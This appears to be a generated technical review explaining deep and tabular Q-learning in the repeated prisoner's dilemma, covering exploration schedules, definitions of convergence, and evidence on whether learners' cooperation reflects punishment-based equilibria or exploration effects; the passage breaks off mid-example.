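# Deep Q-learning in repeated social dilemmas: convergence, exploration schedules and the stability of learned strategies

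## The game, the learning algorithm and what convergence means

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimates as rewards come in. In deep Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 for a single program in a fixed environment. Researchers have since set pairs and whole populations of Q-learners to play social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when everyone acts that way.

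The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. When two Q-learners play it many thousands of times, some pairs come to cooperate, some come to defect, and some keep changing. Economists worry about the cooperative pairs, because two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually want cooperation. Both groups need to know why a pair ended up where it did, and there are three rival explanations. The learners may have found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The cooperation may be a by-product of how the experimenter phased out random exploration. Or the learners may never settle, so that any strategy observed in them is temporary.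 Part of the disagreement is about the word "convergence", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

### The game and its simplest strategies

In each round both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, two cooperators receive R each, two defectors receive P each, and a cooperator who meets a defector receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. One set of numbers will serve as the running example:

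| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 0.8 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1 | P = 0.1 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher reward whatever the other player does (1 against 0.8, or 0.1 against 0). In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, and a discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. The running example uses γ = 0.8, so a reward one round ahead counts for 0.8 of its size and one two rounds ahead for 0.64. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 to each player, and permanent mutual defection 0.5. These numbers follow Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, which fixes T = 1 and S = 0 and illustrates the theory with P = 0.1 and γ = 0.8.

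Exploiting a cooperator gains only 0.2 on the spot. Whether it pays depends on how the other player reacts, and a player can react only to what it remembers. Most of the work on this game gives the players a memory of one round. A memory-one strategy picks the next action from the last pair of actions, which leaves four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first. Two possible actions in each of four states make 16 strategies, and 256 pairs of strategies. Six of the 16 matter most:

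| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies playing without slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | CC every round |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | DD every round |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | Depends on the starting state |
| Grim trigger (memory-one) | C | D | D | D | CC if they start there, otherwise DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | CC within two rounds, from any start |
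| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | CC and DD in turn |

Some papers, including one by Bertrand and colleagues, call win-stay, lose-shift "Pavlov". It punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. After a single accidental defection, grim trigger stays in mutual defection until both players happen to cooperate in the same round.

The last row of the table has caused the most confusion. It shows the policy that cooperates only after mutual defection, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, Meylahn and Schäfer call anti-grim trigger, and Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, call win-shift-lose-shift. Two copies of it cooperate in exactly half of the rounds and earn 0.45 a round on average in the running example, so a cooperation rate of 50 per cent can come from a regular cycle. The shorthand for strategies also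 depends on the order of the states. The string (C, D, D, D) stands for lose-shift in Meylahn and Schäfer, who list the states from DD to CC, but for grim trigger in the order of the table above.

### The Q-learning update

A tabular Q-learner with one round of memory stores eight numbers, one for each combination of a state and an action. The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-valued action from then on. After every round the learner changes one of the eight, the cell for the state it was in and the action it took. The rule is the one that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed:

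Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the two actions a′ available in s′. The expression in square brackets is the target. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the old value moves towards the target.

Suppose α = 0.1 and both players cooperated in the last round, so the state is CC. The learner now defects and the other player cooperates again. The reward is 1 and the new state is DC. If the table holds 3 for defecting after CC, and the higher of the two values after DC is 3.3, the target is 1 + 0.8 × 3.3 = 3.64. The new value for defecting after CC is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3.64 = 3.064, and the other seven cells do not change.

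The figures 3.3 and 3.64 are exact values for a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift against an opponent who does the same, with no slips. After DC both players defect and earn 0.1, which takes them to DD. From there they cooperate forever, which is worth 4, so the state DC is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.3. After CC, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 3.64, so the action-value gap in that state is 0.36. When the gap is small, a short run of bad luck can reverse the order of the two estimated values and so change the strategy.

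Some researchers, including Meylahn and Schäfer, multiply every reward by 1 − γ before the update, which keeps the Q-values between S and T. With γ = 0.8, every value and every gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, so 0.36 becomes 0.072. The ranking of the actions does not change, but comparing gaps from two papers requires checking the reward scaling in each.

### Exploration, and two meanings of ε

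A learner that always took the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, would never test whether its low estimates for other actions were wrong. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the learner mostly takes the greedy action and occasionally takes a random one. The exploration rate, ε, has two definitions.

Meylahn and Schäfer, like Kasberger and colleagues, define ε as the probability of drawing an action at random. With two actions, a random draw picks the greedy one half the time, so the player takes the non-greedy action with probability ε/2. Bertrand and colleagues define ε as the probability of taking the non-greedy action. An ε of 0.1 therefore means a 5 per cent chance of a non-greedy action under the first convention and a 10 per cent chance under the second. With two players, at least one takes the non-greedy action in 9.75 per cent of rounds under the first convention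 and in 19 per cent under the second. Play is fully random at ε = 1 under the first and at ε = 1/2 under the second. It is safest to convert every figure to the non-greedy probability before comparing papers.

Experimenters also differ in what they do with ε over time:

- **Constant.** Meylahn and Schäfer never reduce it, on the ground that pricing programs in a changing market have to go on exploring. *Kant-Q* (2026) holds ε at 0.5 for 300,000 steps while the learning rate shrinks.
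- **Linear decay.** The exploration parameter falls by the same amount each step until it reaches a final value.
- **Exponential decay.** Kasberger and colleagues use ε = e^(−βt), where t counts rounds and β sets the speed. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) multiplies ε by a fixed factor each round but stops at a floor.

Any floor above zero on the exploration rate makes exploration continue forever. Without a floor, a rate of e^(−βt) gives a finite expected number of random draws over an infinite run, roughly 1/β, so exploration eventually stops.

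A few papers replace ε-greedy choice with softmax choice, in which the odds between two actions depend on the gap between their Q-values and on a temperature τ. The probability of the non-greedy action is 1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)), which is 2.7 per cent for the gap of 0.36 and τ = 0.1. Scaling the rewards by 1 − γ reduces the gap to 0.072 and raises the probability to 33 per cent at the same temperature. The same rescaling has no effect on ε-greedy exploration. Softmax also makes non-greedy actions most frequent in the states where the gap is smallest.

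### From a table to a deep Q-network

Learning eight numbers doesn't require a neural network. Researchers use deep Q-networks (DQNs) here because DQNs can handle problems too large for any table, and a small game makes it possible to see what the added components do.

1. The network takes the state as input, coded as a short string of zeros and ones, and puts out two numbers: the Q-value of cooperating and the Q-value of defecting. The player chooses from them by ε-greedy or softmax choice.
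2. The player stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer.
3. For training, the program draws a random batch of stored transitions. Random drawing breaks up the resemblance between successive rounds, though old entries may record an opponent that has since changed.
4. For each transition the program computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), as before, but takes the values of s′ from a target network, a delayed copy of the main one. Without the delay each adjustment would shift the target as well as the estimate.
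5. A loss function measures the distance between estimate and target. With an estimate of 3 and a target of 3.64, the squared error is about 0.41. The program adjusts the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and every so often copies them into the target network.

Step 5 would change only one cell in a table, but in a network all eight values depend on the same weights, so an update for one state can also change the values for the other three. This is one source of instability in deep Q-learning.

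Papers implement this outline very differently. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, give each player a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, copy the target network every 16 rounds, use the squared error and draw a random action with a fixed probability ε of 0.05. They also empty the buffer after every update to remove experience with earlier opponents. Their 32 agents play neighbours on a graph, and in the basic version each sees only the opponent's last action. The networks in that version therefore cannot express win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last action.

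Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a single hidden layer of 96 units and softmax choice with a linearly falling temperature. They use the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, to keep a few extreme rewards from dominating training. Their targets add up the actual rewards from five rounds, where possible, and use an estimate for later rounds. Two papers can therefore both use "a DQN" and have little in common beyond the five steps.

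### Who shares what

The three set-ups that follow differ in how many sets of values exist, which decides what the players can possibly learn.

Each independent learner has its own table or network, updates it from its own rewards, and treats the other player as part of the environment. The two learners can play any of the 256 pairs of strategies, so one can learn to defect while the other still cooperates. Meylahn and Schäfer, like Kasberger and colleagues, study two independent tabular learners, which provides the most direct kind of evidence on the question.

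Bertrand and colleagues prove their theorems for self-play with one table, where both players read their actions from the same Q-values. The second player looks up the state with the two actions swapped, and the learner updates only the cell that the first player used. Because both players share one strategy, only the 16 symmetric strategy pairs can occur. Exploration can still produce a round of CD, but neither player can settle on a strategy that exploits a different one. Self-play removes much of what makes two-player learning hard, so a result from it shows that a mechanism exists but leaves open whether two separate tables would behave the same way.

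Weng and Lee let 900 agents on a square grid share one network, one replay buffer and one target network. Each agent plays its four nearest neighbours and sees their last actions and its own, so there are 32 possible states. Each agent's mistakes affect the Q-values that all the others use. When cooperation collapses in such a population, the sharing may be the cause, and the same collapse might not occur with two independent DQNs.

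The labels in the papers are not always reliable, so readers have to check how many sets of values there are. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), for example, defines independent learners in the usual way but trains all of its "independent" agents through a single network.

### Why the single-agent guarantee fails

For one learner in a fixed environment, Q-learning comes with a proof. Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1, under the following conditions:

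- The environment is a fixed Markov process: the chances of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, and never change.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The rates must shrink slowly enough for the learner to get away from any starting value, and fast enough for the noise to average out.
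- The values sit in a look-up table, and the rewards are bounded.

An experimenter can meet all of these conditions except the first. *Kant-Q*, for example, runs a pair of ordinary independent Q-learners as a comparison for its own algorithm. Their learning rate is n^(−0.7), where n is a growing count. The sum of these rates diverges and the sum of their squares, n^(−1.4), converges, as the theorem requires. Constant exploration at 0.5 meets the condition on visits. The first condition still fails because each learner's opponent is also learning.

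The running example shows how much damage that does. Suppose a learner values the states CC and DD at 4, and CD and DC at 3.3, as above. While the opponent cooperates after CC, the learner's target for cooperating there is 0.8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4, and its target for defecting is 3.64. If the opponent's own learning then leads it to defect after CC, the target for cooperating drops to 0 + 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.64, and the target for defecting becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.3. Defecting is now the better action, although no payoff has changed. If the learner switches to defecting, it changes the opponent's environment in turn, and the cycle continues.

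This is called non-stationarity. Because of it, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, concludes that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, even though they often do well in practice. Their practical success matters as much as the theoretical result, since the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that they will fail. If both players' greedy strategies stop changing and exploration is constant, each player faces a fixed environment from then on and the old theorem applies again, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that the strategies will stop changing.

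Shrinking the learning rate faster does not solve the problem either. After 10,000 updates, a rate of n^(−0.7) has fallen to about 0.0016, and the learner then needs hundreds more visits to respond to a change in its opponent. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore keep α constant so that the learner can still respond, although this violates the theorem's third condition.

One way to restore a fixed environment is to have the players take turns learning. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), one player learns its best strategy while the other keeps its strategy fixed, and then they swap. Each turn is an ordinary single-agent problem. This approach helps identify which pairs of strategies are equilibria (always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can be), but it is of little use for predicting which strategies two players will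 reach when they learn at the same time.

### Four meanings of convergence

When a paper reports that two Q-learners "converged", it may mean any of four things.

Convergence can mean that **the Q-values stop changing**, as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem. With a constant learning rate and constant exploration, they never do, even against a fixed opponent, because every slip changes a value. For example, if both players use win-stay, lose-shift, with α = 0.1 and the values computed above, one slip by the opponent after CC lowers the learner's value for cooperating from 4 to 3.864.

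**The greedy strategy stops changing.** After that slip, cooperating still has a higher value than defecting, 3.864 to 3.64, so the strategy doesn't change. Three such slips on successive visits to CC, with the other values held fixed, would lower the value of cooperating to 3.63, below that of defecting. The values can therefore keep fluctuating forever while the strategy stays constant. Most simulation studies test for a constant strategy. Kasberger and colleagues stop training once neither player has changed its choice in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total, and then measure cooperation over 1,000 rounds with learning switched off.

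How much that criterion shows depends on the exploration schedule. With ε = e^(−βt) and β = 0.0005, a player makes about 2,000 random moves in total, and the chance of even one more after round 40,000 is around one in 240,000. A pair that is cooperating by then will keep visiting only CC, so its choices in the other three states cannot change, because those states are never updated. A hundred million rounds without a change confirm that exploration has ended, but they are very little evidence about whether the strategy would survive a disturbance. In Weng and Lee's evaluation phase, the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps, the strategy also cannot change, because the experimenters have switched learning off.

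**The pair is at an equilibrium.** Each strategy is a best response to the other, taking exploration slips into account. A settled pair need not meet this condition. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves this for Q-learners without memory. When they do not explore, they always settle on both choosing the same action, which can be an outcome that either player would gain by leaving. The same can happen with memory, as lose-shift shows. In the running example, without slips, a player in state DD who follows lose-shift against lose-shift has an expected payoff of 2.44. Defecting once and then returning to lose-shift raises the expected payoff to 2.64. Two learners that have stopped exploring could repeat the cycle indefinitely without discovering this gain of 0.2.

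**The long-run shares of time stop changing.** A pair of learners may keep switching strategies indefinitely and still spend a stable fraction of its rounds in each. Meylahn and Schäfer call this fraction the occupation time. To test whether it has settled, they run each setting from ten different Q-tables for 200 million rounds and compare the time spent in five common strategy pairs. If the largest difference between any two runs is below 0.05, they treat the shares as stationary. Some settings fail the test because the outcome still depends on the starting table at the end. Others are harder to judge. The runs end with similar shares, but each spends very long stretches in one pair of strategies before jumping to another, and a shorter simulation would have recorded only one of those stretches. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, for small enough learning rates, the learners keep returning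 to a certain set of strategy pairs. Their simulations support the conjecture that the shares of time always settle to a single distribution, but this has not been proved.

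## The view that Q-learners find a cooperative equilibrium

Two Q-learners may keep cooperating because each has learned to punish defection. If a defector loses more from the punishment than it gains by defecting, cooperation is each learner's best response and the pair is at an equilibrium. The best-known evidence for this view comes from a pricing game between independent learners. The most exact theory concerns the prisoner's dilemma, but it covers only self-play with one Q-table.

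### Punishment in a pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that set prices simultaneously in each round. Each firm was a Q-learner with its own table and a memory of one round. It chose among 15 prices, from just below the single-round equilibrium price to just above the monopoly price, so each table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 values. The discount factor was 0.95, and exploration decayed as e^(−βt). A session ended when neither firm's greedy price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of the learning rate α and the decay rate β.

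Nearly all sessions converged, after 400,000 to several million rounds. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit from the single-round equilibrium and 100 per cent is the profit of a perfect cartel. The average was between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole range of learning rates and exploration speeds.

High prices alone don't show that the firms found an equilibrium, because a firm that has not learned that undercutting is profitable will also keep its price high. To distinguish the two cases, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of firms whose strategies had settled, forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned strategies. Whatever the size of the forced cut, the other firm responded by lowering its price by about 13 per cent, from the common price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned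 to their old level after five to seven rounds. The deviation reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

When the forced cut was small, both firms cut their prices further in the next round before raising them again. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away, so this pattern is good evidence of punishment. Two control experiments also support this interpretation. Firms without memory cannot punish, and they made only modest extra profits. Punishment should not deter firms that care little about the future, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the profit measure fell to 16 per cent. About 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price.

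The evidence that the pairs were at an exact equilibrium is weaker. For one representative setting (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), Calvano and colleagues computed each firm's true best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing a best response in the states they actually visited. In the rest they came close, and the average loss over all sessions was 0.2 per cent. The firms almost never played best responses in every state, including those they did not visit. The profit measure was 85.4 per cent in the sessions at equilibrium and 84.9 per cent overall. High prices therefore went together with effective punishment but did not require exact best responses. Sessions also settled only once exploration had nearly ended, which is the starting point for a rival explanation of the high prices.

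The firms learned strategies specific to their partners. When the experimenters matched firms with new partners and switched exploration off, the profit measure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Grim trigger never appeared. Accidental price cuts are inevitable while both firms explore, and under grim trigger each one would start a lasting price war. The learned strategies instead brought prices back up. In 92 per cent of sessions, play returned to the usual prices from any of the 225 states.

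### When win-stay, lose-shift sustains itself

The win-stay, lose-shift strategy in the prisoner's dilemma also punishes defection for one round and then returns to cooperation. Whether one round is enough to deter defection depends on the payoffs and the discount factor.

Suppose the opponent follows win-stay, lose-shift, nobody slips, and both players have just cooperated. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round. A player who defects once and then returns to the strategy earns T now, P in the next round, and R from then on. The two plans differ only in the first two rounds, so cooperating is better when

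R + γR > T + γP, which is the same as γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the loss one round later. The comparison is the same after DD, because the opponent cooperates there too. After CD or DC, the opponent defects. Defecting then earns P and leads back to cooperation, while cooperating earns only S and brings another round of punishment, so defecting is always better. In a discounted game, if no single departure from a strategy raises a player's payoff, no series of departures does either, so the inequality is the only condition needed.

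In the running example the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the discount factor of 0.8 is well above it. With the familiar payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the ratio is 2/2 = 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. A player who always defects against it alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. These average 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so any discounting makes defection the better choice.

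### Why tit-for-tat is not a fixed point

Usui and Ueda, in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested all 16 memory-one strategies. For each one, they assumed that both players follow it, solved for the eight optimal Q-values, and checked whether the greedy actions reproduce the strategy. A strategy that passes is a symmetric fixed point, meaning that a learner whose opponent plays it will learn to play it too.

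Only three strategies pass for some range of discount factors. Always defect passes for every γ, and win-stay, lose-shift passes under the condition above. Grim trigger passes when γ > (T − R)/(T − P), which is easier to meet than the condition for win-stay, lose-shift because grim trigger's punishment never ends.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Where they appear | γ must exceed, for grim trigger | γ must exceed, for win-stay, lose-shift |
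|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | Running example | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | Experiments by Bertrand and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | Experiments by Usui and Ueda | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | The familiar textbook payoffs | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |

Tit-for-tat fails because it is not the best reply to itself after a slip. Suppose one tit-for-tat player defects while the other cooperates. Each then copies the other's last move, so they swap roles in every round from then on. In the running example, the player whose turn it is to defect can expect payoffs of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which are worth 2.78. By cooperating instead, that player would restore mutual cooperation at once, which is worth 4.

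Two tit-for-tat players who begin by cooperating never reach this state unless one makes a mistake, and neither gains by defecting first. Tit-for-tat can therefore form a Nash equilibrium, which depends only on the course that play takes. A Q-learner, however, has values for all four states, including those that play never reaches. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the analysis to players who remember two rounds and gives this as the reason a learning equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium.

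A Q-learner may not find a strategy even if it is a fixed point, and may settle on one that is not a best reply. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against an opponent that always played grim trigger, with γ = 0.2 and the payoffs 6, 4, 1, 0. The best reply in this case is to always defect, but the learner ended up with grim trigger. The opponent never cooperated again after the learner's first defection, so the learner had tried defecting after CC exactly once and could not correct its estimate of that action's value. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent take the wrong action one time in a hundred, play returned to CC often enough for the learner to find the best reply.

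### From always defect to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners that start at always defect can leave it even without any exploration, although it is a fixed point for every discount factor. Their self-play theorem starts from always defect and the state DD. The proof has three phases, and only one or two of the eight Q-values change in each. The table below tracks four of the Q-values through the running example, with α = 0.1 and starting values that meet the theorem's conditions.

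| Q-value | At the start | After phase 1 (21 rounds) | After phase 2 (6 more rounds) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after DD | 2 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Cooperate after DD | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.02 | 2.14 |
| Defect after CC | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Cooperate after CC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At first both players defect in every round, so the learner updates only its value for defecting after DD. This value falls from 2 towards 0.5, the value of permanent mutual defection. After 21 rounds it drops below 1.5, the learner's value for cooperating after DD, which it has never tried. The greedy action after DD then switches from defecting to cooperating, which changes the learner's strategy from always defect to lose-shift.

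Both players now cooperate after DD and defect after CC, so play alternates between the two states. The value of cooperating after DD rises towards 2.44. The value of defecting after CC falls towards 2.06, because every defection there produces a round of mutual defection. Six rounds later, it drops below 3, the value of cooperating after CC, another action the learner has never tried. The learner therefore switches to cooperating after CC, which makes its strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

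In the third phase, both players cooperate in every round. The value of cooperating after CC rises from 3 to 4, and the strategy never changes again.

Both switches happen because an untried action has a higher value than the action in use. The theorem therefore needs optimistic starting values, with cooperation valued more highly than the opponent's current behaviour would justify. In the running example, the value of cooperating after DD must start between 0.5 and 2.06. The value of cooperating after CC must start between 2.06 and 4, and above the starting value of defecting after DD. If the value of cooperating after DD started at 0.3 instead of 1.5, the value of defecting would level off at 0.5, still the higher of the two, and the pair would defect forever. If the value of cooperating after CC started at 1.8 instead of 3, the pair would get as far as lose-shift and alternate between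 CC and DD forever. The upper limit of 4 ensures that the value of cooperating rises after the second switch. From a higher start it would fall, and the value of defecting could overtake it again. When Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm from starting values that broke one condition at a time, it did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

Each phase takes on the order of 1/α rounds. In phase 1, each update reduces the distance between the value of defecting and its limit of 0.5 by a fraction α(1 − γ). That distance has to shrink from 1.5 to 1, which takes about ln(1.5)/(α(1 − γ)) rounds, or 20 rounds for α = 0.1 and about 200 for α = 0.01.

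The theorem supports the equilibrium view less than it appears to. Players that share a table and never explore always act alike, so they never visit CD or DC. Win-stay, lose-shift requires defection in those two states, but here the defections are left over from the starting strategy, and the learner never finds out whether they are good replies. It also ends with a value of 2.99 for defecting after CC, although defecting once against win-stay, lose-shift is really worth 3.64. The pair reaches an equilibrium without ever trying the punishment that makes it one. The firms in the pricing game, by contrast, had reacted to each other's price cuts many times while they explored.

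### The theorem with exploration

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners that explore. The pair again starts from always defect in the state DD with optimistic values. The non-greedy probability ε must lie between 0 and 1/2 and be small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to remain a fixed point. For any failure probability δ, the learning rate must satisfy

α ≤ C · log(1/ε)/log(1/δ),

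where the constant C does not depend on γ, α, the rewards or the starting values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches a cooperative strategy within a number of rounds of order 1/α. The theorem counts two strategies as cooperative: win-stay, lose-shift and lose-shift.

The second of these makes the guarantee much weaker, because lose-shift brings cooperation in only half of the rounds and is not an equilibrium. Slips can send the pair back from lose-shift to always defect, and it may go back and forth between the two before it reaches win-stay, lose-shift. In the text that follows the theorem, Bertrand and colleagues describe it as convergence to win-stay, lose-shift, which is more than the formal statement promises. The theorem also concerns reaching a strategy and gives no guarantee of staying there, a separate matter when exploration never stops. (Readers who check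 the paper should take the condition on γ from its Proposition 2.2. A later sentence has T − P in the numerator, apparently a misprint, since that ratio is above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.)

The proof takes ε small enough that few exploratory moves occur during roughly the first 1/α rounds, so the values stay close to those of a learner that never explores. The theorem therefore shows that the pair can learn to cooperate despite some exploration. Exploration doesn't help them discover cooperation, which still depends on the optimistic starting values.

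To test the theorem, Bertrand and colleagues ran the tabular algorithm 100 times for 2,000 rounds at each combination of α and ε, with γ = 0.6 and optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more likely when both parameters were small, as the theorem predicts, and no run reached it at ε = 0.2. They say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer a fixed point at that level of exploration, but by the formula in their appendix it still is one. For these payoffs, the action-value gap after CC falls from 0.76 without exploration to about 0.12 at ε = 0.2, and reaches zero only at about ε = 0.255. The fixed point is fragile at ε = 0.2, however. With α = 0.1, a single slip by the other player after mutual cooperation lowers the value of cooperating by about 0.19, which is enough to reverse the strategy. Frequent slips also make the learner try the optimistically valued actions early, against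 an opponent that is mostly defecting, which can erase the optimism before it has any effect.

These payoffs also favor cooperation. A player who defects gains 0.2 but loses 1.6 in the next round, so win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium with a discount factor as low as 0.125. Bertrand and colleagues varied the payoffs in further runs without exploration, but the required discount factor never rose above about 0.17. None of their experiments comes near the point where win-stay, lose-shift stops being an equilibrium.

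### The same path in a deep Q-network

An experimenter can write any starting values into a table. The starting values of a neural network come from its random initial weights, and it is hard to choose weights that satisfy the theorem's conditions. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained their network for 500 iterations against a player that acts at random. (Their list of settings gives 600.)

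The best strategy against a random player is always defect, so the network starts self-play with that strategy. Its values are still optimistic, because a random player cooperates half of the time. In the running example, exact values against a random player are 2.75 for defecting and 2.6 for cooperating in every state, far above the 0.5 that mutual defection is worth. These values break some of the theorem's conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary. A table that starts from these values, with α = 0.1 and no exploration, reaches win-stay, lose-shift after 12 rounds. Calvano and colleagues started their baseline runs similarly, with the average payoffs a firm would earn against a rival that sets prices at random. In the pricing game, however, less optimistic starting values did not prevent collusion. With values calculated for a rival that always charges the competitive price, the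 profit measure was lower but still well above 70 per cent. Large, constant starting values with no exploration gave almost perfect collusion.

After pre-training, the network played against itself for 10,000 iterations with γ = 0.8. It had a hidden layer of 32 units, a replay buffer with room for a million transitions, and training batches of 16,384. The probability of a non-greedy action fell from 1/2 to 0.01 over 600 steps. The network began to cooperate first after CD, then after DD, and then after CC. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after CD, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

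The network learned differently from the learner in the theorem, which never cooperates after CD. It stopped defecting in that state and later started again, long after exploration had fallen to about 1 per cent, so it must have learned at least this part of the punishment from experience. In this respect the experiment is better evidence for the equilibrium view than the theorem is. However, it consists of only five runs of one network. Bertrand and colleagues report no run without the pre-training, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on it.

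### One table or two

The theorem relies on self-play most when the strategy switches. When the value of defecting after DD drops below the value of cooperating, both players start to cooperate in the same round, because they read from the same table. Their first attempt at cooperation earns 0.8 in the running example. Two players with separate tables would also switch together if the tables started with identical values and neither player explored. If the starting values differ, or if a slip changes only one table, one player switches first. That player cooperates alone and earns 0, and its value for cooperating may fall before the other player switches.

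Agents that learn separately can still learn to cooperate. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave each of two agents its own Q-table, with starting values near zero and a small, constant exploration rate. When the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, both agents came to act like win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated most of the time. Otherwise they came to tolerate each other's defections, cooperation broke down, and they shifted to always defecting. Both results fit the idea that cooperation lasts only while the players punish defection, and neither depends on a shared table or pre-training.

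Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They reply that cooperation still appears "most of the time" without it, citing simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which two separate learners switch between several strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most often. This claim is weaker than the theorem, because a pair that keeps switching has not settled at an equilibrium, even if it spends most of its rounds at one. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that proving a result for such a pair would require working out the long-run distribution of its strategies, which they leave to future work.

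## The view that cooperation is a by-product of how exploration ends

Q-learners sometimes cooperate even when they cannot punish defection. A learner without memory has no record of its opponent's last move, so it cannot react to a defection. Its table holds two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When neither player can react, defecting yields a higher payoff in every round, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Cooperation between two such learners therefore needs another explanation, and sceptics of the equilibrium view suspect that it also accounts for some of the cooperation that other researchers have attributed to punishment.

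### Cooperation without memory

The clearest case is in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). Two players each start every round with two dollars and either keep them or put them into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. If both invest, each receives 2g. If both keep their money, each has 2. If only one invests, the investor ends up with g and the other player with 2 + g. This is a prisoner's dilemma for every g in the range, but the gain from defecting, 2 − g, shrinks as g rises.

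Each player was an independent Q-learner with α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and initial Q-values above the value of permanent cooperation. Exploration was constant at ε = 0.1, so each player chose the non-greedy action 5 per cent of the time. The pairs learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with short, irregular spells of mutual defection.

The cause is how often a learner updates each value. While cooperation is the greedy action, the learner updates its value in 95 per cent of rounds and the value of defecting in only 5 per cent. When defection becomes the greedy action, these percentages reverse. The value of the action it now takes less often becomes outdated, because it still reflects how the opponent behaved before the switch.

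The running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.1) shows how this brings two memoryless learners back to cooperation. Suppose both are cooperating, and player A has tried defecting often enough to value it almost as highly as cooperating.

| | A: cooperate | A: defect | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While both cooperate | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
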